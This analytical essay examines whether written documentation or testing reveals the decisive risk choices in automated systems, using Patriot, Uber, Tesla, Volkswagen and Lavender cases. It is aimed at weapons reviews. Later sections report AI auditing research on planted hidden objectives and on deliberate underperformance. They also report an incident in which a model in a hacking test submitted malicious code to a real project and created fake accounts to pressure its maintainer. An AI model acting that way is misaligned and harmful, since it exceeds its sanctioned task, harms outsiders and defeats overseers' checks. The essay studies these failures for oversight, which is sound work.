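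The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the conference, told AFP that this work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The decision does not settle whether the instrument will be legally binding. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledges that people could view it positively or negatively.

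Løvold concludes that states serious about regulation will have to pursue it outside the convention. A smaller group could agree on stronger limits there, as states did with anti-personnel mines, but a treaty binds only the states that join it. Reviewers in Russia or the United States would not have to apply limits their governments had rejected.

Reviewers elsewhere may take possible limits into account before any treaty exists. Buchan notes that some states already consider future legal developments, probably to avoid paying for weapons that the law may soon prohibit or restrict. Goussac and Liivoja expect national reviews to implement whatever limits states agree on, and think reviewers' experience in the meantime can inform the negotiations.

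## Whether the decisive choice is written down

Those who would rely on documents and those who would rely on testing disagree partly over a factual question, whether the documents record the choices that turn out to matter. Developers may write such a choice down, and a reader may then notice its importance in time or overlook it. Developers may also never write it down, or may conceal it from the people who must approve the system. Few automated systems have a public record detailed enough to show which of these happened, and most of those that do are not weapons.

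### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot is a ground-based missile system, and this battery's main job was to protect troops from Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its crew could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

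The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an electronic identification signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were "very broad" because they were based on the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it began descending towards its base. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

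Broad criteria protect the battery against missiles that nobody expected the enemy to have. Narrow criteria might not cover such a missile, which could then destroy the radar, kill the crew and leave nearby troops undefended. But broad criteria also endanger friendly pilots whenever their aircraft fly like a missile. Whoever programmed the worldwide criteria decided how to divide the risk between people on the ground and friendly pilots, perhaps while thinking only about making the list complete.

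How well this trade-off worked depended on the mix of missiles and aircraft in the sky. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The batteries also fired at two coalition aircraft, killing three people.

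The board estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the true figure was two million, they made one fatal mistake per million observations, a rate that an engineer reading a specification might have thought excellent.

The criteria were one of eight contributory factors, which the inquiry listed without ranking them. The other seven were:

- The rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.
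- Crews trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had about a minute to decide, and if they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.
- The battery was operating on its own with limited communications, because some of its equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew therefore had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
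- The battery had not loaded the codes for an unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The Tornado's own identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
- The procedures for returning aircraft did not take account of where the Patriot batteries were.
- The instructions to aircrew about flying without working identification equipment were misleading.

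A reply to the encrypted identification signal would have prevented the misclassification, however broad the criteria were. Calling the criteria the decisive choice is therefore partly hindsight.

The criteria were coded into the software, so someone with access to it or its design papers could have found them. The published summary does not identify the documents that recorded them. To see the danger, a reviewer would also have needed to know the speeds and heights at which coalition aircraft returned to base, which the Tornado followed correctly, and how often identification equipment failed. The Defense Science Board notes that this equipment had already performed poorly in many training exercises. Different organisations probably held these facts, and a reviewer who had only the Patriot's file would have seen a sensible list of missile characteristics. Most likely, the choice was written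 down and nobody noticed its importance.

A legal review might have approved the criteria even if the reviewers had understood all this, because targeting law's protection of civilians does not cover a force's own or allied aircrew. The same criteria would have raised a legal question if civilian aircraft had been flying similar descents nearby. The Tornado case is therefore evidence about what a file can reveal, and does not show that a weapons review failed.

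### Uber and pedestrians away from crossings

On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no pedestrian crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the car's decisions from its recorded data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian.

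The software predicted where an object would go partly by assigning it a goal. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to pedestrians who were away from a crossing. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could still predict a person's path from their movement if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian, but each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of where the object had been. It therefore kept treating the woman as stationary or as travelling along the next lane.

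Uber knew that pedestrians jaywalk. It used motorised dummies on a closed course to train the employees behind the wheel to watch for jaywalkers, and those employees told investigators that they routinely met them while testing. By the time of the crash, Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. But the people who designed the path prediction had not given the software a way to account for jaywalkers.

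Uber's choice not to predict the paths of pedestrians outside crossings seems to have been unwritten. Uber may have recorded the limitation somewhere, but specifications rarely list the cases they omit. A specification saying that the software predicts the paths of pedestrians at crossings would have looked complete to a reader who didn't think to ask about pedestrians elsewhere. No state official was in a position to ask, because Arizona did not require Uber to submit an application before testing.

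Uber's second choice was deliberate. When the software recognised an emergency, it held off braking for one second so that it could check whether the danger was real or the employee could take over. Uber said it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. After that second, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. If hard braking could only reduce the speed of the impact, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown instead.

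In Tempe, the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, so the pause used up nearly all the remaining time. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour just before it hit her. Braking at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared slows a car by almost 16 miles per hour each second.

A reader could have recognised this as a choice between false positives and false negatives, because it specified a delay and a limit on braking. But the reader might have accepted it, since the design relied on an attentive person to take over. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond. The employee in the car was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB found that her failure to monitor the road was the probable cause of the crash.

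Evidence that the design relied too heavily on the person behind the wheel was in other records. In the eleven months before the crash, Uber had identified 18 employees who broke its rule against using phones in the test cars. It had also recently stopped putting a second employee in each car. A reviewer who read only the software's specification would have learned the operator's duties but not how operators actually behaved.

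After the crash, Uber removed the pause and let the car brake hard to soften an impact. It also changed the software to consider that a pedestrian might cross anywhere and to keep an object's history when its classification changed. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the car started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

### Tesla's rolling stop

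Tesla's "rolling stop" function is the clearest case of a written choice that someone noticed before any known injury. It let cars with a test version of the company's Full Self-Driving software roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Tesla set out the conditions under which the function worked in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

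The function operated only if the driver had switched it on, every road at the junction had a stop sign, and the car was moving at less than 5.6 miles per hour. The software also had to detect no relevant moving cars and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the junction. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road entering the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. If any of these seven conditions failed, the car came to a complete stop.

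The function gave drivers a quicker, smoother journey but put anyone the sensors missed at risk. A reader can see this in the list of conditions without technical training, because the law requires drivers to stop at a stop sign and the function, by definition, does not stop. Weapons reviewers seldom have such a clear standard to compare a setting with.

Even so, the function was in use for almost 15 months before the regulator and Tesla met to discuss it. Tesla released it in October 2020, and Lambert writes in *Tesla is hit by ‘safety recall’ of all Full Self-Driving Beta cars* that it went "mostly unnoticed". The regulator and Tesla met on 10 and 19 January 2022. The day after the second meeting, Tesla decided to disable the function in the 53,822 affected cars, which it could do with a software update. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*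 describes the recall as proactive. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries connected with the function.

The seven conditions also contain choices that the recall report does not state. Someone had to decide which pedestrians are "relevant" and how confident the software must be before it counts one as detected. A pedestrian scored just below that threshold does not prevent the car from rolling through. A regulator could object to the whole function without knowing the threshold, but a reviewer who wanted to permit rolling stops under safe conditions would have needed to know it.

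Removing the written rule may not have removed the behaviour. Fortune (2023) reports that a wider recall in February 2023, covering nearly 363,000 Tesla vehicles, again listed failure to come to a complete stop as an example of unsafe driving at junctions. This may have been a different fault, but a reviewer who had struck the function from the specification could not have assumed that the cars would now stop.

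### Volkswagen's emissions software

To sell a diesel car in the United States, a manufacturer must get a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The process resembles a document-based weapons review in that the manufacturer submits a written application with test results and the agency can refuse approval. The application must describe and justify every device that changes how the emissions controls work in response to conditions such as speed or temperature.

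From 2006, Volkswagen employees developed software that recognised the standard driving pattern of the official laboratory test. During the test, the emissions controls worked fully. On the road, the software reduced their effectiveness, and the cars emitted harmful nitrogen oxides at up to 35 times the legal limit. Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi installed versions of the software in about 585,000 vehicles sold in the United States and did not mention it in their applications for regulatory approval.

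The value choice is easiest to see in the larger of the two engines, which cleaned its exhaust with a solution of urea and water. Using enough of the solution on the road would have required more frequent servicing and a bigger tank, which would have left less room for luggage. Audi's engineers therefore put luggage space and convenience ahead of the people who would breathe the exhaust.

Volkswagen employees did write about the software internally. In the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, the company admitted that an engineer had emailed colleagues in May 2006 to warn them that one function served only to beat the test and that they must not use it in the American cars. Other engineers objected that autumn, but a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012, engineers used a document to explain the software to two senior supervisors, who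 each told them to destroy the document.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. Two of the three cars they tested emitted up to about 40 times the laboratory limit. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. For more than a year, they gave false explanations to the EPA and California's air regulator, which asked increasingly specific questions and ran its own tests. The regulators then threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, an employee disobeyed instructions and told the Californian officials that the cars treated emissions differently in the laboratory and on the road. The company formally admitted the deception two weeks later.

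The measurements showed that something was wrong, but the reason emerged only after another 17 months, a credible threat to refuse approval and an employee's disobedience. The case for relying on the file depends on the reviewer's power to withhold approval until the developer answers, and these events partly support it. But that power works only if the reviewer can check the answer. In January 2015, the Californian regulator refused to approve the larger engine until Audi confirmed that the engine did not have the same problem. Audi employees falsely gave that assurance on 24 March, and the regulator approved the engine the next day.

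Punishment can discourage concealment. Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine, and according to the Department of Justice, one of the company's three convictions was for obstructing justice by destroying documents. Weapons developers might face similar penalties for deceiving a ministry, but secrecy makes it harder for an outside university to test their products. A ministry also has a stronger interest in discovering that a weapon misses its targets than that it endangers foreign civilians.

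### Lavender

The Israeli military and the journalists who have reported on Lavender disagree about what it is, so any classification of its value choices must be provisional. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call, describes an AI system that marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. According to Common Dreams, Abraham spoke to six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets.

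The anonymous accounts describe two settings that would be value choices: the score above which the system marked a person as a suspected fighter, and the number of civilian deaths the army would accept in an attack on such a person.

Ynetnews reports, again from unnamed sources, that the military approved extensive use of Lavender after an intelligence unit checked a random sample of its results and found them 90% accurate. The Guardian reported that the system had identified 37,000 people, according to UPI (2024). If one in ten was an error, about 3,700 people were wrongly listed. Errors would probably have been most common just above the cut-off, because the 90% average also includes people with much higher scores. A reader who saw only the average could not tell how doubtful the cases near the cut-off were.

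In an excerpt of Abraham's report published by Longreads (2024), one officer says that people usually spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male. At that pace, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Such a check would catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but not a male civilian.

The Israeli military denies the central claim. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF (Israel Defense Forces) said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives whom the military may attack. The IDF said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition, and that it assesses the expected civilian harm individually for each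 target. It also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The Washington Times (2024) reported the denial on the evening the investigation appeared. Four days later, according to UPI, a military spokesman defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets.

Outside assessments cannot fully resolve the dispute. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence research institute RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully verify the reported claims without access to the military's systems.

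If the officers' account of Lavender is correct, the people who chose the cut-off and the accepted number of deaths understood the importance of those choices, and orders or messages probably recorded them. A legal review of the software could still have missed both settings, even in a state that reviews decision-support systems, because commanders could change them once the software was in use. If the military's account is correct, the alleged cut-off did not determine whom the military attacked, and the choices that mattered were the judgements of individual analysts and commanders.

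### Sorting the cases

Uber appears twice in the table because its two choices had different histories.

| Case | The choice | Record before it became public | How it came to light | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | How broadly to define an anti-radiation missile | Programmed criteria; the design papers are not public | Inquiry after two deaths | Written and unnoticed (probable) |
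| Uber, path prediction | Whether to expect pedestrians away from crossings | None known | Investigation after a death | Unwritten (probable) |
| Uber, emergency braking | How much braking to give up to avoid false alarms | Design protocol with a set delay and limit | Investigation after a death | Written and noticed inside the company (probable) |
| Tesla | Whether to roll past a stop sign | A user setting with defined conditions | Regulator's meetings with Tesla | Written and noticed, after a delay |
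| Volkswagen | Whether to clean the exhaust outside the test | Internal emails and a document that supervisors ordered destroyed | Road tests, questioning and an employee's disclosure | Concealed |
| Lavender | Where to set the cut-off and how many civilian deaths to accept | Unknown | Anonymous officers | Unsettled, because the military disputes the account |

Documents sometimes do contain the decisive choice, as with the rolling stop, which was plain to anyone who read its conditions. But even a complete specification is not always enough, because a reader may need facts from other files to see why a setting matters, as with the Patriot's criteria and the Tornado's route.

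The Patriot, Tesla and Volkswagen cases are also relatively easy tests of document-based review, because the Patriot's criteria, Tesla's conditions and Volkswagen's software were all coded behaviour. The Uber crash suggests how much harder it is to document learned behaviour. An engineer could have recorded that the software assigned no goal to jaywalkers, but could hardly have predicted that it would classify a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and then as a bicycle.

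The table cannot show how often each outcome occurs. These cases are well known because someone died, a regulator intervened or an insider talked. When a reviewer finds a dangerous threshold in a file and the developer corrects it, there is usually no accident and no public report, so the table understates what documents achieve. It also omits choices that nobody has discovered yet, which biases it in the other direction. Hindsight also distorts the picture, because an investigator knows which setting to look for, while a reviewer beforehand may face thousands of settings that all look reasonable. No public weapons review file exists for the Patriot or Lavender, so neither case shows what lawyers read.

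Better evidence would come from files as they stood on the day of approval, for systems selected without regard to what happened to them later. A defence ministry could give these files to a group of lawyers and technical advisers and ask them to list every choice that shifts risk from one group of people to another. A second group would look for the same kinds of choices with access to the code, the training records, the developers and the systems themselves. The ministry could then measure how much the documents reveal by calculating what share of the important choices found by the second group also appear on the first group's list. It should also count how many harmless settings each group flagged, because a group could catch every important choice simply by flagging everything.

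Small samples would not settle the question. If the first group found all of 30 important choices, that would be encouraging, but readers who miss one choice in ten would still do so about 4% of the time. The ministry would need more choices from many systems, including enough systems with learned recognition to compare with those that follow written rules. It could also plant choices itself, for example by lowering a threshold or removing a category of civilian vehicle from the training data, and see whether the readers found them. The ministry would already know the right answers for planted choices, but they would not show how well readers detect choices that nobody realised they had made.

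## Whether testing reveals what the documents leave out

Volkswagen left its emissions software out of its applications for approval, and researchers found the effects by driving the cars on ordinary roads. Testers could expose a value choice missing from an autonomous weapon's documents the same way if they ran enough trials in conditions that resemble combat.

### What a clean run of trials proves

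If the imagined drone flew past 300 civilian lorries and attacked none of them, its true error rate could still be above zero. A drone that wrongly attacks one lorry in 1,000 would make no mistakes in 300 passes about 74% of the time. Statisticians therefore ask how high the error rate could be before a run with no mistakes became unlikely.

If the drone attacks each civilian lorry with probability *p*, and the passes are independent of one another, the chance of *n* passes without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

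(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 tests without a mistake, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a mistake. A single mistake raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of tests, so the testers would need about 47,000 tests to support the same claim.

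These figures suggest that the test matrix for a functional review includes too few passes. It has 100 for each of its 120 combinations of distance, weather, terrain and light, so even a perfect score in one combination gives an upper bound of only 3% on the failure rate there. Reviewers who had set a limit of 1% would need 300 clean passes per combination, or 36,000 in all. They could pool the original 12,000 passes and get a bound of 1 in 4,000, but it would apply only to the average across all the conditions tested, so a drone could meet it and still be dangerous at dusk in the rain.

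Testing can't practically rule out very rare errors. Under one assumption about how often Patriot batteries observed friendly aircraft in Iraq, they made one fatal mistake per million observations. The US Army would have needed about three million observations without such a mistake before the war to show that the rate was lower.

The passes also have to be independent. Testers could borrow 20 lorries and drive each one past the drone 1,500 times, for a total of 30,000 passes. But if the drone's mistakes depend mainly on a lorry's shape and paint, the repeated passes add little, and the trial can rule out only that more than about 14% of lorries are at risk. Simulation has the same weakness, because a computer can produce a million passes but builds them all from the same stock of digital vehicles and the same assumptions about weather.

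### Why war breaks the calculation

The 3/*n* bound holds only for the conditions the testers sampled. Testers cannot pick vehicles at random from a war that has not started, the way a factory inspector picks light bulbs from a production line. Assaad and Dorsey consider it almost impossible to assemble a dataset that captures every aspect of a military environment, because battlefields differ in terrain and population and civilians come and go. They think simulation cannot fully reproduce these conditions either.

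Even a large trial can be misleading if its mix of conditions differs from the mix in battle. Suppose the drone never errs in clear air but attacks one civilian lorry in 200 when there is smoke. The testers run 30,000 passes, of which 300 are in smoke. They have a 22% chance of seeing no mistakes, in which case they would report an error rate below 1 in 10,000. That report would be correct for the mix they tested. But in a battle where half the passes are in smoke, the drone would wrongly attack one civilian lorry in 400, which is 25 times the reported limit.

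The enemy will also deliberately change the mix of cases the drone meets. Once it learns that the drone ignores lorries loaded with hay, it will load its own lorries with hay, and a case that was rare in the trials will become common. Civilians adapt too, and families fleeing at night might drive in convoy with their lights off, as soldiers do.

A weapon's users can also take it outside the conditions in which it was tested. Assaad and Dorsey give the example of Project Maven, an American military program that began as a tool for analysing video. Its operators experimented with it and later used it for targeting, a shift they call "intention creep". An error rate that is harmless when software sorts footage for an analyst may be unacceptable when the same software helps pick targets, so the original tests could not have shown whether the new use was safe.

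Failures in testing are informative even when the trials are unrepresentative. A single dive on a farmer's lorry shows that the drone can make that mistake, whereas a clean run means little unless the trials resemble the conditions of use. Testers therefore have good reason to include difficult cases that random trials might miss, such as army-surplus lorries, unusual loads and vehicles half hidden by trees. Nobody knows how often these cases will occur in use, so reviewers also need random trials to estimate the error rate.

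### Models that test alike and behave differently

Difficult cases can also reveal differences between models that look identical on an ordinary test. In the standard demonstration, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when developers train the same model more than once.

Developers usually test a model on examples set aside at random from the same collection as the training data. Training is *underspecified* if it could produce many models that do about equally well on those examples. Suppose every army lorry in the collected images is green and has a high chassis. One model could learn to rely on the colour and another on the chassis, and both could score 100% on the test. But the first would classify a farmer's low green pickup as an army lorry, and the second would not.

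D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in four areas: computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from patients' health records. They used training procedures of the quality that companies use in real products. In each area they trained several models, changing only something arbitrary such as the random seed, a number that determines details like a model's starting weights. They confirmed that the models did equally well on the ordinary test, and then gave them *stress tests* of three kinds:

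- Some compared a model's performance on different groups, such as patients with different skin types.
- Some used data that differed from the training data in a known way, for example images with added noise or from another instrument.
- Some changed one detail of an example to see whether the model's answer changed when it should not.

In all four areas, models that had matched on the ordinary test differed on the stress tests. The researchers found the same effect in three simpler cases, including one from medical genomics.

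The models differed from one another and did not all get worse together, which suggests underspecification rather than a misleading clue in the training data. A misleading clue pushes every model towards using it. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. In Shaya's radar networks, the training data similarly favoured using the ground around each vehicle. With underspecification, the data do not favour one clue over another, so which one a model uses depends on chance differences in training.

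A defence ministry could therefore retrain the drone's recognition model on the same images, to the same specification and with the same test score, and get a weapon that endangers different drivers. A random number would determine which drivers were at risk. The specification could not record this as a choice because nobody chose it, and the closest anyone came to doing so was accepting the first model that passed.

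This strengthens the case for testing but limits what reviewers can infer from a test. The results apply only to the weights tested, so a retrained model needs new tests even if the documents have not changed. Developers can use this variation between models by training twenty copies, stress-testing them all and fielding the one that endangers the fewest civilians. D'Amour and colleagues found signs that requiring a model to behave well on stress tests need not lower its score on ordinary tests.

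Later researchers have kept finding the problem. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate cancer prediction, lists stress tests that revealed it in medical images, language tasks and clinical predictions. It also describes a method by Hinns and colleagues for comparing which features of the data each model relies on. An engineer could use this method to discover that one copy of the drone's model relies on a lorry's wheels and another on the road surface, without waiting for a case in which the two disagree. These studies did not involve weapons, but two of D'Amour's four areas involved image recognition, which is also the drone's task.

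### Written rules and language models

With language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, testers can compare learned behaviour directly with a written specification. ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, publishes a detailed account of how its models should behave and trains them to follow it.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for situations that such rules fail to settle. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a model to choose between two legitimate values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. In one, a user asks for a paragraph, with no caveats, telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. Twelve models from four companies answered each request, and the researchers scored how strongly each answer favoured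 each value. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most models diverged on more than 70,000.

Five of the twelve models were OpenAI models trained under the same written rules. All five complied with the rules on 76.1% of a random sample of 1,000 requests, and on 17.9% of a sample of requests on which they had disagreed strongly. All five broke the rules on 5.1% of that second sample, often because two rules conflicted and any answer would have broken one of them.

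Some of the models behaved differently even when they all complied with the rules. When asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some then suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, while others offered nothing further. The rules allowed both responses, so someone who knew only that a model complied could not have predicted which one a frightened user would get.

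Reading the rules did not produce agreement either. The researchers gave three of the twelve models, including one of OpenAI's, the complete rules and had them judge whether the OpenAI models' answers complied. Each pair of judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time. The three together scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed, for example, over a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution at the parent's request. One judge accepted it because it contained nothing false, and another rejected it because the omission was misleading.

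The researchers wrote the requests to create conflicts, so the figures do not show how often models disagree in everyday use. The five OpenAI models also differed in size and design, which may explain some of their disagreements. The judges were language models, so human lawyers might have agreed more often. Even so, the study is good evidence that developers can write long, careful rules, train several models on them, and still leave important behaviour open.

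### Searching for behaviour that developers have hidden

An investigator who suspects the documents are incomplete can question the model itself. Researchers have tested how well this works by planting a behaviour in a model and asking investigators to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its developers scored it and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the hidden objective. But it also cites another exercise, in which teams that could only run the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

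AuditBench repeats this kind of search on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the models in two ways not to admit it, which made 56 models. An AI investigator then questioned each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The investigator could make ten guesses at the end of each session and succeeded if any was right.

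Ordinary conversation alone succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied openings for the target model to continue. Tools for examining a model's internal calculations helped with the easiest models to investigate, but on average they worsened results for those with the stronger training against confession. For the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2%.

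The investigator was good at finding behaviours that appeared in ordinary answers, such as flattery, but bad at finding those that depended on a particular circumstance. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic, an AI company, and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this in ordinary conversation, because it had no reason to claim to work there. It found the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts when it had a tool that made the model generate messages from imaginary users, many of whom mentioned Anthropic.

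The tests also differed in which behaviors they revealed. Investigators given summaries of ready-made test conversations identified the habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 using ordinary conversation. For concern about animal welfare, the summaries led to only 37 correct identifications, compared with 60. Even when the summaries clearly described one model growing steadily more excitable as a conversation went on, investigators mistook this for flattery. The Patriot's broad criteria may have gone unnoticed in much the same way.

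These success rates come from one small investigating model and would probably rise with a stronger one. The planted behaviours may also have been unusually easy to find, since Sheshadri and colleagues created them through narrow extra training, which can leave recognisable traces.

### When answers and conduct differ

As a shortcut, a reviewer might ask a system what it would do, but an incident in July 2026 shows why the answer may be worthless. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a language model made by Anthropic. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and the testers had deliberately left its internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).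 In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

During the run, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. The researchers returned to the point just before the model submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. In some trials they let the model continue the task, with a simulator supplying the replies so that nothing reached the internet. In others they asked it about the maintainer.

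After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But with all 16 edits in place, it attacked in every sample when it carried on with the task. It usually stopped attacking only when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Even if it had attacked in none of the 25, the upper bound on its attack rate would have been about 11%. Five of the six other models also frequently attacked in circumstances where they had answered that an attack would harm real people.

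The reasons the models gave were unreliable too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about the maintainer, all of them supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Mythos 5 used such arguments more than any other model. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers keep such files.

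A larger experiment put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, and four others did so in 0.3% to 8%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. When they held back, Opus 5.5's written reasoning mainly described an attack as harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5's mainly described practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack in an exercise with fewer obstacles.

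Even the zero may not be reassuring, because newer Anthropic models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 did that their conduct was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models had improved or become better at recognising tests. They also caution that all their evidence comes from hacking exercises and that much of it depends on what the models wrote about their own reasoning.

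### What carries over to target recognition

The drone's recognition model takes in an image and produces a score. It does not follow written instructions, answer questions or detect that it is being tested. The AISI findings therefore do not suggest that it would perform well on the test range and badly in war because it had detected the test. It may still do so because only the range looks like its training images.

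The findings apply more directly to decision-support software built on language models. Such a program might rank buildings as possible targets and write a paragraph justifying each one. It could correctly tell an officer that striking a building would endanger civilians and still rank that building first. The written justifications would also go into the records that reviewers read. AISI's results suggest that reviewers should check them against the underlying intelligence, since a program can give plausible reasons for a choice without having weighed the evidence.

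More generally, AuditBench suggests that testers will miss behaviour that depends on a rare circumstance unless they recreate that circumstance. If someone had tampered with the drone's training images so that it ignored any vehicle with a white cross on the roof, testers would find out only if they painted a white cross on a lorry's roof. The method would also need adapting, because the most successful tools work by getting a model to produce text, and a recognition model has no comparable output to read.

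In Zhang's study, three judges read the same rules and disagreed about a quarter of the answers or more. The people who label images for the recognition model also work from written instructions, so they may disagree about unmarked green lorries. Reviewers could measure this disagreement cheaply by having several people label the same few hundred images.

### What a proof adds

Tests cover only the cases that testers run. *Formal verification* covers every case within stated limits by proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. It has taken experts years of work, so it has been impractical for most projects. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had gone undetected for years.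 Anthropic carried out the work with Theorem, a verification company.

The proofs began with existing tests for libraries in a Google project that looks for faults by *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any make it crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 of these test programs would finish normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. A 64-megabyte file contains more than 500 million bits, each 0 or 1, so testing could never try every possible file. The proofs assume a mathematical model of one type of chip and operating system, so a real machine that differs from the model might behave differently.

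Reviewers do not have to trust the AI that writes a proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a small, verified program checks every proof and rejects any invalid one. A defence ministry could run this checker itself, even on a proof the manufacturer supplies.

The checker can confirm that the code has the stated property, but not that anyone chose the right property. A library for opening image files could be proven never to crash and still swap the colours in every picture. For the drone, engineers could prove that the software never releases a weapon when the score is 0.9 or lower. They could prove the same just as easily for a threshold of 0.5, and neither proof would show how many civilian lorries score above the threshold.

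Recognition is even harder to verify, because a proof needs an exact statement of what it is proving. "The drone never attacks a civilian lorry" is too vague because nobody can define a civilian lorry in terms of pixels, which is why the drone needs a learned model. Engineers can, however, state precise properties of the coded parts, such as the abort command, the response to a lost link and the rule for breaking off when people are nearby.

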